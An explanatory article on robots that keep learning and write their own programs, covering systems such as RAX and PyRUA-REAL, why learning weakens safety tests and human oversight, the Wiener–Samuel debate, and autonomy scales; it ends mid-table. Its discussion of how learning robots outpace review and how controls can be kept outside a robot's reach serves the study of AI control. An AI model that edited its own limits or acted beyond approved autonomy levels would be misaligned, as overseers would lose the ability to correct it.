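# Autonomy and external control of robots that keep learning and write their own plans and programs

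## How does a robot keep learning and write its own programs?

A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings, computes what to do next, and moves a physical part such as an arm, gripper, wheel, or leg. For most of the history of industrial robots, an engineer measured the workspace and wrote a program for one job, and the robot repeated that job until somebody rewrote the program. Some newer robots keep learning after they are put to use, which is called continual learning. Such a robot may behave differently next month than it does today, even though nobody has edited anything.

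A policy is the rule by which a robot picks its next action from what it senses. A plan is a sequence of steps toward a goal, such as "open the drawer, put the banana in, close the drawer". A robot program is code that turns sensor readings into movements, with branches for different situations, loops for retries, and checks on whether a step worked. These categories overlap, since a program that reads the cameras and picks actions is itself a policy, and many programs compute a plan as they run. A skill library is the store of programs that a robot has learned and can reuse. Autonomy is how far a robot chooses its actions, sub-goals or goals without a person's approval. External control is any check, limit or stop on a robot that the robot cannot change, such as a speed limit inside a motor controller that the learning software cannot access.

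### Learning in weights and learning in code

*A Survey of Robot-Learning Techniques* (Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues, 2026) sorts the field by where robots store what they learn. Some store it in the weights of a neural network, others in programs.

A neural network is a large function, and its weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts. The usual type in robotics is the vision-language-action model, which takes in camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) writes this kind of model, called a policy, as $\pi_\theta(A_t \mid o_t, g)$. Here $o_t$ is what the robot senses at time $t$, $g$ is the instruction, $A_t$ is a short run of upcoming actions, and $\theta$ stands for the weights, which change as the model learns.

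The same paper describes up to 96 robots learning this way while sharing one policy. Each robot attempted the task, and an operator marked the attempt as a success or a failure and reset the scene. Successful attempts went into a common store. After a failure, the software took up to three seconds of camera and joint data from just before the end, searched the store for the most similar stretches of successful attempts (typically ten), and gave them extra weight in the next round of training. For example, when one robot fumbled a phone while putting it in a box, the shared policy got extra training on that moment from the movements of robots that had got through it. Success at packaging phones rose from 79.2% to 98.3%. Across five real tasks, the final policies succeeded in 93.3% to 99.2% of trials on robots that had contributed no training data.

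The standing difficulty with this approach is forgetting. The same weights serve many skills, so training on a new one can spoil an old one. Engineers can replay old data during every update, but *Towards Human-like Physical Intelligence* (2026) points out that this remains costly for large models. Another remedy, elastic weight consolidation, adds a penalty to the training objective:

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i(\theta_i-\bar\theta_i)^2$$

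In this formula, $\bar\theta_i$ is the old value of weight $i$, $F_i$ estimates how much earlier tasks depended on it, and $\lambda$ sets the overall strength of the penalty. Changing a weight that matters to an old skill therefore incurs a larger penalty.

When a robot learns by writing code, the model's weights don't change. A coding agent, meaning a language model that writes, runs and revises code over many steps, controls the robot through a set of tools and updates a folder of files from day to day. *EmbodiedEvo* (Li, Chi and colleagues, 2026) keeps two kinds of file. "Skills" are executable procedures, such as grasping an object, lifting, and checking whether the object came along. "Lessons" are notes on when a procedure applies and how it tends to fail. A person can usefully read these files, unlike a model's few billion weights.

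*Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Han, Luo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes learning from other improvement by what survives a declared reset and helps with later, independent attempts. A robot that misses a cup, looks again and corrects its aim has adapted, but it hasn't learned in this sense if it starts the next attempt without that correction.

*Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, by Richard Fikes, Peter Hart and Nils Nilsson, explained in 1972 how Shakey, a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute, could reuse its own plans. After Shakey's software worked out a plan, it replaced the particular rooms and boxes with variables and stored the result. People still wrote every basic action. *Code as Policies*, by Jacky Liang and colleagues, showed in 2022 that a language model, given an instruction and a list of functions for seeing and moving, could write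 working Python that combined them, and could also write functions missing from the list. As Jena and colleagues note, that system did not use what happened during a run to change its code. Voyager, a 2023 agent in the video game Minecraft, added memory by building up a library of programs through open-ended learning, in which the learner sets itself new goals and acquires skills nobody specified. The systems of 2026 combine these abilities and run on physical hardware that can hit things.

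### One skill from start to finish

RAX (Robot Agent eXploration) is a good system to examine closely because its developers reported failed runs as well as successful ones. In *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave a coding agent the tools to operate a robot: camera images with depth, motion commands, a gripper, and some geometry helpers. The agent could not modify the interface that separated it from the low-level controllers and safety limits. The language model's weights did not change, and on the real robots the agent received no human demonstrations.

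One task was to open the drawer of an air fryer, put a banana in the basket, and close the drawer. The robot was a single Franka arm on a table with three depth cameras.

The agent made its first attempt without a program. It requested an image, issued a movement, checked the result, and issued another. This took about 75 minutes, including exploration. The arm and cameras were in use for about three of those minutes, and the model's computation took up nearly all the rest. Gripping the handle from the front, as a person would, left one of the arm's joints too little room for the pull, so the agent gripped the handle's short upper bar from above and pulled it out in 3 cm steps. The agent also found a way to fit the 18 cm banana into the basket, which was 19 cm wide. The banana touched the fryer when dropped from a level hand, but went in when the hand was tilted by 60 degrees.

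The agent also measured the fryer and recorded the numbers, which became the basis of the program. The program models the fryer as a fixed body with a drawer that slides along one line. On each new run, it locates the body by fitting a circle to the dark points at lid height in the depth image. Every point on a circle with centre $(a,b)$ and radius $r$ satisfies $x^2+y^2=2ax+2by+k$, where $k=r^2-a^2-b^2$. This equation is linear in $a$, $b$ and $k$, so ordinary least squares finds them in one step, and the radius follows from them. The program repeats the fit six times, discarding the points farthest from the current circle each time, and rejects any lid whose radius falls outside 4.5 to 8 cm. On the final run, the fitted radius was 6.3 cm. The program locates the handle, the banana and the basket rim in a similar way. It is about 1,500 lines of Python and uses no learned object detector.

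This step makes the method different from recording a movement and playing it back. The program computes the movement from what the cameras show, so it can still work when somebody moves the fryer.

The agent then tested the program unattended, running it nine times and revising it between runs. The operator reset the scene and shifted or turned the fryer when the agent asked. One run ended when the arm's elbow struck a camera, and three others stopped partway and had to be restarted. Four ran unattended without problems, including one with the fryer moved and one with it rotated. In the last run, the program opened the drawer by 13.1 cm, put in the banana and an orange ball, and left the handle within 3.5 mm of where it started. This took three and a half minutes. Program runs needed about 20 seconds of computation, compared with 72 minutes for the first success.

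Four of the nine runs were clean, but the runs took place during development, and the later version was clearly better than the earlier ones. Nine is still a small number of runs, and runs counted as successes based on the agent's own measurements.

When a RAX program's perception or planning fails, it raises an exception, labelled "Unsure" in the system's design, and returns control to the agent. The clearest example comes from a different task, in which an operator hid a cube under one of four cups and shuffled them. In the ninth trial, the operator hid the cube in a new way, by dropping it into an upright cup and turning the cup over. The program didn't detect any hiding event that it covered, so it stopped without moving the arm. The agent wrote a detector for the new case, tested it on the recordings of all the trials so far, and resumed. The robot had the cube 98 seconds later.

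The exit works only for surprises that the program's checks can detect. After wiping a soy-sauce stain, the wiping program once reported the table clean when thin streaks remained, and a person had to ask for a second wipe.

After a program succeeds without supervision, RAX can store it as a skill that later sessions can call. Huang and colleagues tested this on a wheeled two-armed robot, the Rainbow RB-Y1, by giving it one instruction covering six chores: move a chair aside, stack two cups, put the cups and a banana in a basket, lift the basket onto a cabinet, push the chair back, and move a box. Skills from five earlier sessions covered most of the work, and the agent wrote new code for the rest. The robot completed all six chores in each of three trials. The third trial took 98 minutes, with the agent at every checkpoint. An operator stood by throughout all three trials and gave advice.

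The larger numbers come from simulation, where the researchers could run thousands of tests. The figures below are percentages, and the first two rows include partial credit.

| Benchmark | Kind of work | RAX | Strongest learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboDojo, 7 tasks | two arms at a table | 78.3 | 24.9 |
| BEHAVIOR-1K, 6 tasks | long household chores | 46.5 | 8.2 |
| HumanoidArena, 7 tasks | a walking humanoid | 89.8 | 81.9 |
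| DexJoCo, 11 tasks | arms with multi-fingered hands | 96.7 | 65.3 |
| LIBERO-Pro, 40 tasks | one arm, objects in unfamiliar places | 84.4 | 42.3 |

More practice usually helped, sometimes abruptly. The score for plugging in a charger rose from 26% after four practice episodes to 94% after eight. The score for hanging mugs never got past 39.2%, even after 64 episodes. The household result also needs a caveat, because on five of those six tasks the agent stayed in control during the test, and on three of them it had also received reports about how its program had done on the other test scenes.

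An example from LIBERO-Pro shows how a robot can learn by changing its code. RAX had a program that put a bowl in a cabinet drawer and worked in all 50 standard scenes. When the perturbed version of the test moved the cabinet to the other side of the table and turned it to face the other way, the program failed in all 50 scenes. The agent added a readable 36-line layer that mirrors the coordinates, and narrowed a detector that had mistaken a wine bottle for the drawer. The revised program succeeded in all 50 perturbed scenes.

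### Practice in simulation and practice on hardware

A robot can also rehearse in a simulation that it builds itself. *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics* (Rao, 2026) describes Google's model Argon controlling Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, fitted with an arm, to throw soda cans into a bin with a foot pedal. Argon built a jointed model of the bin in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and practised balancing on three legs there. The real Spot then stepped on the pedal and dropped the can in. The human prompt had asked for two checking agents, one to confirm that the foot was over the pedal and the other that the hand was over the bin before it let go. In another demonstration, Argon had a simple arm set a fallen mug upright and put a crumpled napkin inside, without any practice. These demonstrations show that Argon can do such tasks, but not how often it succeeds.

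In *PyRUA-REAL*, Wang, Bi and colleagues (2026) did most of their practice on physical arms and split the work between two coding agents. A "researcher" agent picks the approach and sets the conditions for giving up on it. An "engineer" agent writes the code, runs the trials and diagnoses failures. Agents commonly keep patching the same bad idea, so when patching stalls, the problem goes back to the researcher.

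The pair worked on eight tasks with two Franka arms and produced programs for seven of them that run without a language model. The first success took from an hour and a half (collecting blocks in a bowl) to 45 hours (pushing a T-shaped block into position). The programs kept improving afterwards. For example, the time to stack and unstack a tower of five blocks fell from 285 to 156 seconds.

The paper's headline figure is an average success rate of 91.1% across the eight tasks. It pools attempts made during development, across many versions of the code, so it doesn't measure how reliable any one finished program is. The simulation result is a better measure because the team froze its programs before testing them. They scored 84.42% across RoboDojo's 42 tasks. On the same leaderboard, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which operates the simulated robot directly, scored 22.48%.

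The eighth task was plugging in an Ethernet cable. After ten days, the program had failed all four recorded attempts when working alone. The robot succeeded in 10 of 17 attempts when GPT-6 Astra made decisions between the stages of movement.

That result supports keeping an agent available during the work, but the need for throughput favors running the finished program alone. On stacking and tic-tac-toe, Wang and colleagues found that an agent writing code during the task took nearly five times as long as the finished program, mostly because the robot stood waiting for the model.

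### What works in 2026, and what still fails

Robots already combine learned weights with code, and some of the best results come from doing so. In *ENPIRE*, published in June 2026, coding agents developed policies on real robots, using methods that ranged from hand-written rules to training a network. They reached 99% success on jobs such as sorting pins into a box and cutting a zip tie. In *RoboEvo²* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), when the neural policy fails, a coding agent searches for a program that succeeds from the same situation, and the successful run becomes training data for the policy. After eight rounds on LIBERO-Pro, the success rate had risen from 11.0% to 84.1% for the policy alone, and from 30.4% to 90.5% for the policy together with its programs.

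Some of these methods are already in commercial use. 张 (2026), in *减少对海量训练数据和人工编程的依赖，AI智能体让机器人快速掌握新技能*, reported in China's *Science and Technology Daily* on a team at Berkeley whose AI agents write robot programs and test them in simulation. One program made a robot knock over the metal rod it was supposed to wipe, because the program relied on a wrong estimate of the rod's weight. The agents used video of the accident to revise both the simulation and the program. Ambi Robotics applies the method to data from its parcel-sorting machines, and the resulting updates run on about 30% of its American fleet.

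Stored experience accounts for much of the gain. Li and colleagues tested the same model on the same scenes, and its success rate rose from 8.50% without the skills and lessons from earlier practice to 30.17% with them. The failures without them were rather basic. In a game of tic-tac-toe, the gripper twice reached the right position but closed on nothing, and the robot used a third of its permitted actions before it held a piece. When it had to copy a demonstration, it started moving before the demonstration had finished.

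Tasks that need precise contact remain hard for robots even with practice. Li and colleagues still list precise insertion and handling liquids as weak points. RAX fitted metal pegs into holes with a tenth of a millimetre to spare, but a person supervised the whole session, and the agent never ran that task unattended.

Success also depends heavily on which language model writes the programs. *Predictive Code Worlds* (2026) reports that ASPIRE, a coding agent that repairs its own robot programs and saves the repairs, succeeded 63.8% of the time with the small model Qwen3.8-Flash and 98.8% with Claude Opus 5.5. A success rate for one of these systems therefore means little unless the model is also given. Better scaffolding can make up part of the difference. With the method that *Predictive Code Worlds* proposes, the same small model succeeded 89.4% of the time.

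A robot can also learn the wrong lesson when its record of what happened is mistaken. During PyRUA-REAL's tic-tac-toe game, the program rejected a good move because its detector mistook two touching rings for one. It reported that the piece was 80.6 mm off target, when the true error was 5.7 mm. The agent opened the image, counted the rings and fixed the detector. If it had relied on the reported error, it would have tried to correct a movement that was already right.

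Gains can be modest, and they can reverse. *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* (2026) improved a neural policy together with the agent directing it, but success in new test trials on three real tasks rose only from 38.3% to 50.0%. *ReSkill* (2026) followed a robot that put tools away in a box while a coding agent revised its skills after each round. By the tenth round, the robot succeeded in 33 of 40 attempts. The agent then changed how the robot set down pliers, first by stopping the descent on contact and next by adding a fixed pressing distance. Both edits sound sensible, but success fell to 26 of 40 and then 27 of 40. Forty attempts is a small sample, so some of the drop may be luck, but both revisions did worse than the tenth-round version.

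## Why does learning make control more urgent?

The pliers edits are a small example of how a robot that learns can change after it has been tested. Suppose a person had tested and approved the tenth-round version of that robot. One round later, it was running different code and doing worse. The argument for urgency starts from this gap between the tested version and the running one, and also relies on three other points: robots can act with few pauses, they can do permanent damage, and there will be a lot of them. Those three points also apply to many machines that never learn, so it matters how much learning adds to each.

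### A safety test covers one version

Suppose a maker wants to show that a robot causes harm in fewer than one action in 10,000. The maker runs $n$ trials and sees no harm. If every action has the same probability $p$ of causing harm, independently of the others, then the chance of a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which a record that clean would turn up only 5% of the time:

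$$(1-p)^n=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

For the bound of $3/n$ to equal 1/10,000, the maker needs $n=30{,}000$ trials without a harmful action. If one harmful action occurs, the bound rises to about $4.7/n$, and the maker needs about 47,000 trials in total, with no other harmful action.

Published robot results fall far short of this. If RAX's air-fryer program were frozen, four runs without a fault would rule out only failure rates above 53%, by the exact formula. At just under three minutes each, 30,000 runs would take 58 days of continuous operation, not counting the time to reset the scene.

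When a robot learns, an untested version replaces the tested one. Some evidence from the earlier tests may still apply, depending on what changed.

Suppose the robot recorded everything it sensed during its 30,000 clean trials. An engineer can feed those recordings to the new program with the arm switched off, and compare its commands with the old ones. If every command matches, the new program would have produced the same 30,000 clean trials, and the old bound carries over whole. (This assumes that the commands depend only on what the robot recorded, and that nobody tuned the new program to match the recordings.) If the commands differ in a fraction $d$ of trials, the worst case is that all of those trials end in harm, so

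$$p_{\text{new}}\le p_{\text{old}}+d$$

If $p_{\text{old}}$ is 1 in 10,000 and $d$ is 1 in 1,000, the guarantee weakens from 1 in 10,000 to 11 in 10,000. The engineer can recover some of the loss by testing the trials that differ. The $d$ terms add up over many updates, which is one simple way a safety case can weaken.

This method suits learning in code much better than learning in weights. Adding a branch for a situation the old program never encountered doesn't change behavior in the old situations, unless the branch runs in them by mistake. Retraining a neural network usually changes its output a little everywhere, so $d$ is close to 1 and the formula provides no guarantee.

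Revised programs need to be compared by behaviour, because the number of changed lines doesn't show how much the behaviour changed. Huang and colleagues report that when an operator replaced the hidden cube in the cup game with a red wedge, RAX's agent kept 20 of the program's 41 functions. Separate tests of those 20 functions still hold, but the whole program needs retesting because the unchanged functions may now receive their inputs from changed ones. On the wheeled robot, the agent revised its chair skill to grasp 4 cm deeper after two failed grasps. This small edit changes where the fingers go every time the robot moves a chair.

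Evidence about a part of the system also stays valid if learning can't change that part. On RAX's real robots, separate software checks each command before the robot moves. It rejects any command that would exceed the workspace or joint limits or make the robot's own parts collide. The agent can't edit this software, so tests of it remain valid however often the agent's programs change. But the software prevents only the problems it checks for. The arm's elbow still struck a camera, and the rear of the wheeled robot still hit a cabinet when the robot turned on the spot.

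Test results can stop applying even to a robot that never learns. RAX's original drawer program ran without failure in 50 standard scenes, which puts an upper bound of about 6% on its failure rate under those conditions. But the trials covered only one arrangement of the room, and the same code failed every time once the cabinet had moved. Learning also makes test results out of date, and it does so during the robot's ordinary work, possibly several times a day.

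### The pauses disappear

Once RAX's agent has turned a task into a finished program, running the program avoids most of the computing time the agent needed. Huang and colleagues measured this reduction on the air fryer task and three others. In the table, the Bandu tower is a stack of irregular blocks, with seven pieces in the program's run and six in the agent's.

| Task | Computation at first success | Computation in a later run | Robot or simulator time |
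|---|---|---|---|
| Air fryer, real arm | 72.3 min | 18 s | 2.9 min, then 2.5 min |
| Bandu tower, real arm | 17.2 min | 10 s | 9.3 min, then 10.9 min |
| Loading a car, simulated | 123 min | 4 min | over an hour |
| Making toast, simulated | 17 min | 6 s | not reported |

The arm itself hardly sped up, but the long pauses disappeared. During the first air-fryer run, an operator could use them to look at the scene, read what the agent was about to do, and object. Nobody had designed the pauses as a safety measure, but they could serve as one. The finished program spreads its 18 seconds of computation over the whole job, so no pause is long enough for a person to approve each step. The written record also shrank, from about 262,000 tokens (short pieces of text) that the language model produced during the first success to about 2,000 while it monitored the program's run.

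An operator still has two and a half minutes to watch and stop the robot. RAX's real robots move only while an operator has armed them, and disarming halts them immediately. The operator can therefore react to a robot arm heading for a camera, but can't tell that the program has fitted its circle to the wrong dark object, at least until the arm sets off in the wrong direction.

People therefore have to review the program carefully before it runs. Compiling the task into code helps because a person can read the whole program and take as long as necessary. If an agent instead decides each step during the run, there is nothing complete to read in advance.

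Control becomes more urgent because the code changes so fast. In the cup game, the agent wrote a new detector, tested it on old recordings and resumed, and the robot had the cube 98 seconds later. No reviewer could responsibly read and approve new perception code in that time. A person can follow a tabletop arm's movements much more easily than changes to its program.

### Some damage is permanent

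A robot's operator can restore the previous program after a bad update, as a software company usually can, but this doesn't undo the harm if the robot has already hit someone or something.

RAX's agent learned sensible rules from its accidents. After the wheeled robot hit the cabinet, the agent checked every later movement of the base against the floor area the base would sweep. After the elbow hit the camera, the agent kept to ordinary arm postures. It later refused to pick up a banana because the forearm would have passed within about 1 cm of that camera, and it asked the operator to move the banana. But the agent learned these rules only after the accidents, which may be acceptable when the robot hits a cabinet but not when it hits a person's hand.

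Most of the errors in these experiments were repairable. Operators put objects back, and the agent recalibrated the camera it had bumped. Whether an error does lasting harm depends mainly on the robot's strength, its speed and what it can reach, so a strong robot that repeats one fixed movement can injure somebody as badly as one that learns.

To improve, a learning robot has to explore by trying actions that nobody has tried in that place, and some of them will be bad. Practice in simulation removes part of this risk, but only for the errors that the simulation reproduces.

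### Small error rates multiply

Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, consider a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99% of the time, which leaves 100 mistakes a day. Most mistakes are harmless, so this isn't an estimate of injuries. But the target of one harm in 10,000 actions looks much less strict for this robot, because it means one harm every day.

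A more reasonable target might be one harm per robot per year, or one in 3.65 million movements. The $3/n$ rule requires about 11 million trials without harm to support that rate. One robot would need three years to complete them, and nobody could change its behaviour during that time.

A fleet of a thousand robots running the same version would make 11 million movements in little more than a day, so large numbers speed up testing as well as multiply the harm. But these robots would already be at work, and the people around them would be part of the test.

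Robots that share what they learn can also fail together. The 96 robots described earlier all ran one policy, and Huang and colleagues suggest sharing verified skills across fleets. A skill with an undetected fault would then spread to every robot, whereas one engineer's mistake stays in one factory when machines are programmed separately.

Shipments of humanoid robots are growing fast from a small base. Rachman and colleagues put them at about 2,500 in 2024 and a projected 82,000 in 2026. Robotics & Automation News' *Interview with Generative Bionics CEO* (2026) cites a lower projection from Counterpoint Research of more than 50,000 for 2026. Even that would be about twenty times the 2024 figure. These figures don't measure how many of the robots keep learning after delivery, and humanoid shipments are a poor proxy for that.

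### Wiener and Samuel

The dispute over learning and control is nearly as old as learning machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (*Science*, May 1960), the MIT mathematician Norbert Wiener took game-playing programs as his main example. A simple program scores each possible move by adding up weighted factors, such as pieces gained and freedom to move. A learning program also reviews past games and adjusts the weights to match the ones that led to wins. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, such programs could beat their programmers at checkers. Wiener concluded that the programmers no longer had fully effective control of them.

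His argument applied even to machines no cleverer than people. He granted that people might eventually understand anything a machine does, but this could happen long after the machine had finished, just as a driver may react only after the car has hit the wall.

Wiener also saw that being able to stop a machine isn't enough, because somebody has to know when to stop it. He compared lacking this knowledge to ataxia, a condition in which patients have working muscles but cannot stand because their bodies send back no information about their position. He wrote that people had better be sure they have given a machine the purpose they really want if its action is "so fast and irrevocable" that they lack the data to intervene.

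One of his examples does not involve speed. A bottle factory runs for maximum output, and a huge stock of unsold bottles bankrupts the owner, who learns too late that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written a checkers program that learned, replied in *Science* in September. In extracts in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he argues that a machine has no will and that, unless it malfunctions, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He says any intentions it appears to have are the programmer's own, or follow from them by rules the programmer chose.

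*Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964) reported that Samuel expected programs to modify their own rules, to modify the way they modified them, and to program other machines. But people would first have to show them how, which would require people to understand more, so he expected control to grow along with capability. Samuel allowed for one possible exception, a machine as complex as a brain that acted independently. He thought building one was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night.

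Nobody told RAX's agent how to grip the air fryer's handle or how to make the banana fit. Samuel could fairly answer that people had supplied the task, the tools and the language model, and that everything else followed from those. Both descriptions are correct. Samuel and Wiener disagreed partly because a result can follow from what people put in without any of them being able to foresee it. Wiener was right that control depends on foresight, because a person who sets limits has to know what needs limiting.

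Samuel also told Burck that his checkers program beat him because it did in a few seconds an analysis that would take a person years. This explanation let Samuel deny that the machine was original, but it conceded more about speed than he may have intended, and it did not solve Wiener's problem of the two time scales.

The part of Samuel's case that has held up least well is the idea that engineers would have to understand how a capable machine works before they could build it, and that this understanding would keep people in control. Engineers now train networks with billions of weights to control robot arms, but they can't explain what most of those weights do.

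Samuel's point about will has held up better. People chose every task that RAX carried out. Some open-ended learners set their own goals, but *Acceptable Misalignment* (van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026) describes them as doing so by following signals such as novelty, surprise or growing competence. Designers build those signals in, so the resulting goals are still derived from human ones in Samuel's sense. The same paper distinguishes rules that fix what a robot will do from general heuristics, which leave open the goals it will set itself and the skills it will acquire. A designer who writes only the heuristics has authority over the robot's goals without knowing in advance what they will be.

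For decades, Samuel seemed to be right. Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, called Wiener's fears "largely unjustified", but noted that Wiener in 1952 had greatly underestimated what computers would be able to do. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* also says that Wiener's prophecies didn't come true. That is a fair judgement of the predictions of machine dominance and ruin, but it is weaker evidence about learning robots, because most machines in those decades ran programs that changed only when people rewrote them.

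### Fixed jobs and frozen learning

The best argument against urgency is that most robots still repeat a single job. About 5 million industrial robots are in use, and Rachman and colleagues describe most deployed robots as single-purpose machines that do tasks such as spray-painting cars over and over. They call the more versatile ones glitchy. Van Lier and colleagues worry about open-ended learning, but they concede that its most autonomous form is far from what industry needs, since makers mostly build robots for a specific purpose. When a robot always does the same job in the same place, its test results can stay valid for years.

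A maker can get much the same benefit for a learning robot by letting it learn in the laboratory, then freezing the result, testing that version and selling it. Current methods allow this. In RAX's main simulation tests, the agent submitted a program, which then ran without the agent on new scenes. The PyRUA-REAL team also froze its programs before the RoboDojo tests. Even the robots that share a neural policy learn in rounds of training, so a maker can test a fixed version between rounds.

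The freeze has to cover everything that shapes behaviour, including programs, notes and skills. A maker could truthfully say that a robot's model doesn't learn after sale even if its skill library grows every night. RAX's programs can also call an outside model, such as Google's Gemini, to identify objects. If the supplier replaced that model, the robot might start to recognise things differently even if no file on the robot changed.

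Freezing a robot's learning also has a disadvantage for the buyer. Van Lier and colleagues point out that learning on the job is most useful when people give vague instructions or the surroundings keep changing, and both are common in homes. They add that giving a robot a specific purpose limits where it will work, but its designers still can't foresee everything it will learn there. The customers with the most reason to want continual learning will therefore probably have the robots that are hardest to test.

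In current practice, robots learn but people keep some control over them. Ambi Robotics keeps learning from its parcel sorters but delivers the results as updates, so the company can test each one before release. RAX's real robots learned while they worked, but an operator had to arm them and stayed available to help. As of December 2026, a strong robot that rewrites its own programs and works unsupervised among members of the public is not a normal product.

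The argument for urgency is therefore mostly about the next few years. Rachman and colleagues report that Jie Tan, a director of robotics at Google DeepMind, expects robots in daily life in five to ten years, and that two years earlier Tan's estimate was perhaps ten. Until then, freezing is a sound default wherever a robot could hurt somebody, though a frozen robot gives up more often. In the cup game, a frozen program would have stopped in front of the cups, as the real one did, and then waited for a person.

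## How is autonomy measured, and when should a robot ask first?

Engineers use "autonomy" to mean both how little help a robot needs and how much it chooses for itself, which are separate quantities. A frozen robot that stops in front of the cups and waits for a person to help lacks autonomy in the first sense. Most published scales measure only the need for help, so a learning robot can come to choose much more for itself without its score changing.

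### Human involvement and choice of goals

Sheridan and Verplank set out the best-known scale in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a review of how people remotely control the arms and sensors of undersea vehicles. The scale lists ten ways to divide the work between an operator and a computer. The table paraphrases the version that Sheridan published with Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens in 2000.

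| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing: the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Narrows the list to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the person vetoes it within a set time |
| 7 | Acts, then tells the person |
| 8 | Acts, and tells the person only on request |
| 9 | Acts, and decides whether to tell the person |
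| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person |

If the operator doesn't respond, perhaps because they have gone to answer the phone, a level 5 machine waits, while a level 6 machine goes ahead.

Later scales for robots use the same idea. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) lists the ten Levels of Robot Autonomy, which run from manual control through shared control to full automation. *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction* (Kim, Anthis and Sebo, 2024) reviewed 500 papers and found 235 that stated or implied a definition of autonomy. Of these, 178 defined it by how little a human operator is involved while the robot runs, and only three by how far the robot itself pursues a goal.

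Van Lier and colleagues use a scale that is based on what the robot chooses, not on how it is supervised. At the lowest level, a person sets the goal and the robot finds the means. Higher up, a person still sets the final task, but the robot splits it into sub-goals. RAX belongs at this level because people chose every chore, while the agent chose sub-goals such as measuring the fryer. At the highest level are open-ended learners, whose only assignment is to learn as much as they can.

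The two scales can rank the same robot very differently. A robot vacuum that cleans its assigned rooms while nobody is home scores high on any scale of human involvement, but it chooses little more than its route. If the maker updates it to set its own practice goals, such as learning to push doors open, but makes it wait for its owner to tap "yes" before every movement, it ranks near the top for choice and only at level 5 on the 1978 scale. The owner also has less control than level 5 suggests, because each movement can look harmless to somebody who doesn't know its purpose.

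Researchers sometimes confuse a robot's independence from human intervention with its cognitive abilities. Kim and colleagues cite one study in which more autonomy increased people's trust in a robot and another in which it reduced trust. The first study appears to have varied human intervention, and the second the robot's cognitive abilities. Definitions of autonomy differ in the same way, and a robot vacuum meets some but not others. It fits the definition in the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026), which calls a robot autonomous if it can perceive and pursue its objectives without direct outside guidance. It doesn't fit the definition in the standard ISO/IEC 22989, which requires that a system can modify "its intended domain of use or goal" (quoted in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, 2024).

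A maker should therefore report both. *Toward Autonomous Clinics* recommends something similar for medical robots, because a single label can hide who sets the goals and who approves high-risk actions.

### A robot that learns when to ask

A single autonomy level is too coarse for a whole robot, since a delivery robot may handle corridors well and doors badly. *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, AAMAS 2020) proposes that a robot pick a level for each action in each situation and learn from people's reactions which level works best.

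The method starts from an ordinary planning problem with states $s$, such as "in front of a blue door", and actions $a$, such as "open it". Each action has a cost, and $T(s,a,s')$ is the probability that it leads from $s$ to $s'$. The robot looks for the policy that reaches its goal at the lowest expected cost.

A competence-aware system adds levels of autonomy to this problem. Its state consists of the situation and the level the robot has just used, and each action specifies a movement and the level at which to carry it out.

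| Level | What the person does | Feedback to the robot |
|---|---|---|
| No autonomy | Performs the action | None |
| Verified | Approves or refuses beforehand | Approval or disapproval |
| Supervised | Watches, and takes over if necessary | Override or no reaction |
| Unsupervised | Nothing | None |

An "autonomy profile" lists the levels of autonomy that the robot may use for each action in each situation, and the robot can't plan outside it. Basich and colleagues advise designers to start with a tight profile where failure would have serious consequences, such as near pedestrians, and a looser one where the consequences would be minor.

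The robot doesn't know in advance how people will react, so it keeps a running estimate $\lambda$ of the probability of each reaction. This estimate enters directly into its predictions:

$$P_{\text{verified}}(s')=\lambda(\text{approve})\,T(s,a,s')+\lambda(\text{refuse})\,[s'=s]$$

$$P_{\text{supervised}}(s')=\lambda(\text{no reaction})\,T(s,a,s')+\lambda(\text{override})\,\tau(s,a,s')$$

The bracket equals 1 if the robot stays where it was and 0 otherwise, and $\tau$ is the probability that a person who takes over brings the robot to $s'$. Suppose a robot opens a certain door in 80% of attempts. If people approve 90% of its requests, it gets through the door with probability $0.9\times0.8=72\%$ per request. If a person instead watches, takes over 20% of the time and always gets the robot through when they do, the probability is $0.8\times0.8+0.2=84\%$. The planner then adds a penalty for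 the person's time at each level and picks the plan with the lowest total penalty.

A robot that has worked only with approval has no data on how people would react if it worked under supervision. It therefore occasionally tries neighbouring levels of autonomy, favouring those with a low expected cost. It must get a person's permission before trying a level outside its profile, a rule that Basich and colleagues call gated exploration.

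They define the robot's competence as the level with the lowest expected cost if it knew exactly how people would react. Their theorem is that the robot's choices converge on this level from any starting estimate of people's reactions, under four conditions:

- The person answers identical questions the same way, apart from rare slips.
- The probability of each reaction depends only on the current situation and action, and doesn't change over time.
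- The robot keeps encountering every situation and trying every action in it.
- The person would permit every level on some path from the starting level to the best one.

In the proof, enough feedback makes the estimate match the person's real reactions, so the robot can work out which level of autonomy is best. Exploration always leaves some chance of moving to a neighbouring level, so the robot eventually reaches the best one.

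This did not take long in simulation. A delivery robot crossed a campus with busy crosswalks and coloured doors. The meaning of the colours differed between buildings, and the robot had to learn it from feedback. The table gives the share of the robot's actions at each level when it repeated one delivery.

| Level | First episode | Episode 25 | Episode 100 | Episode 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
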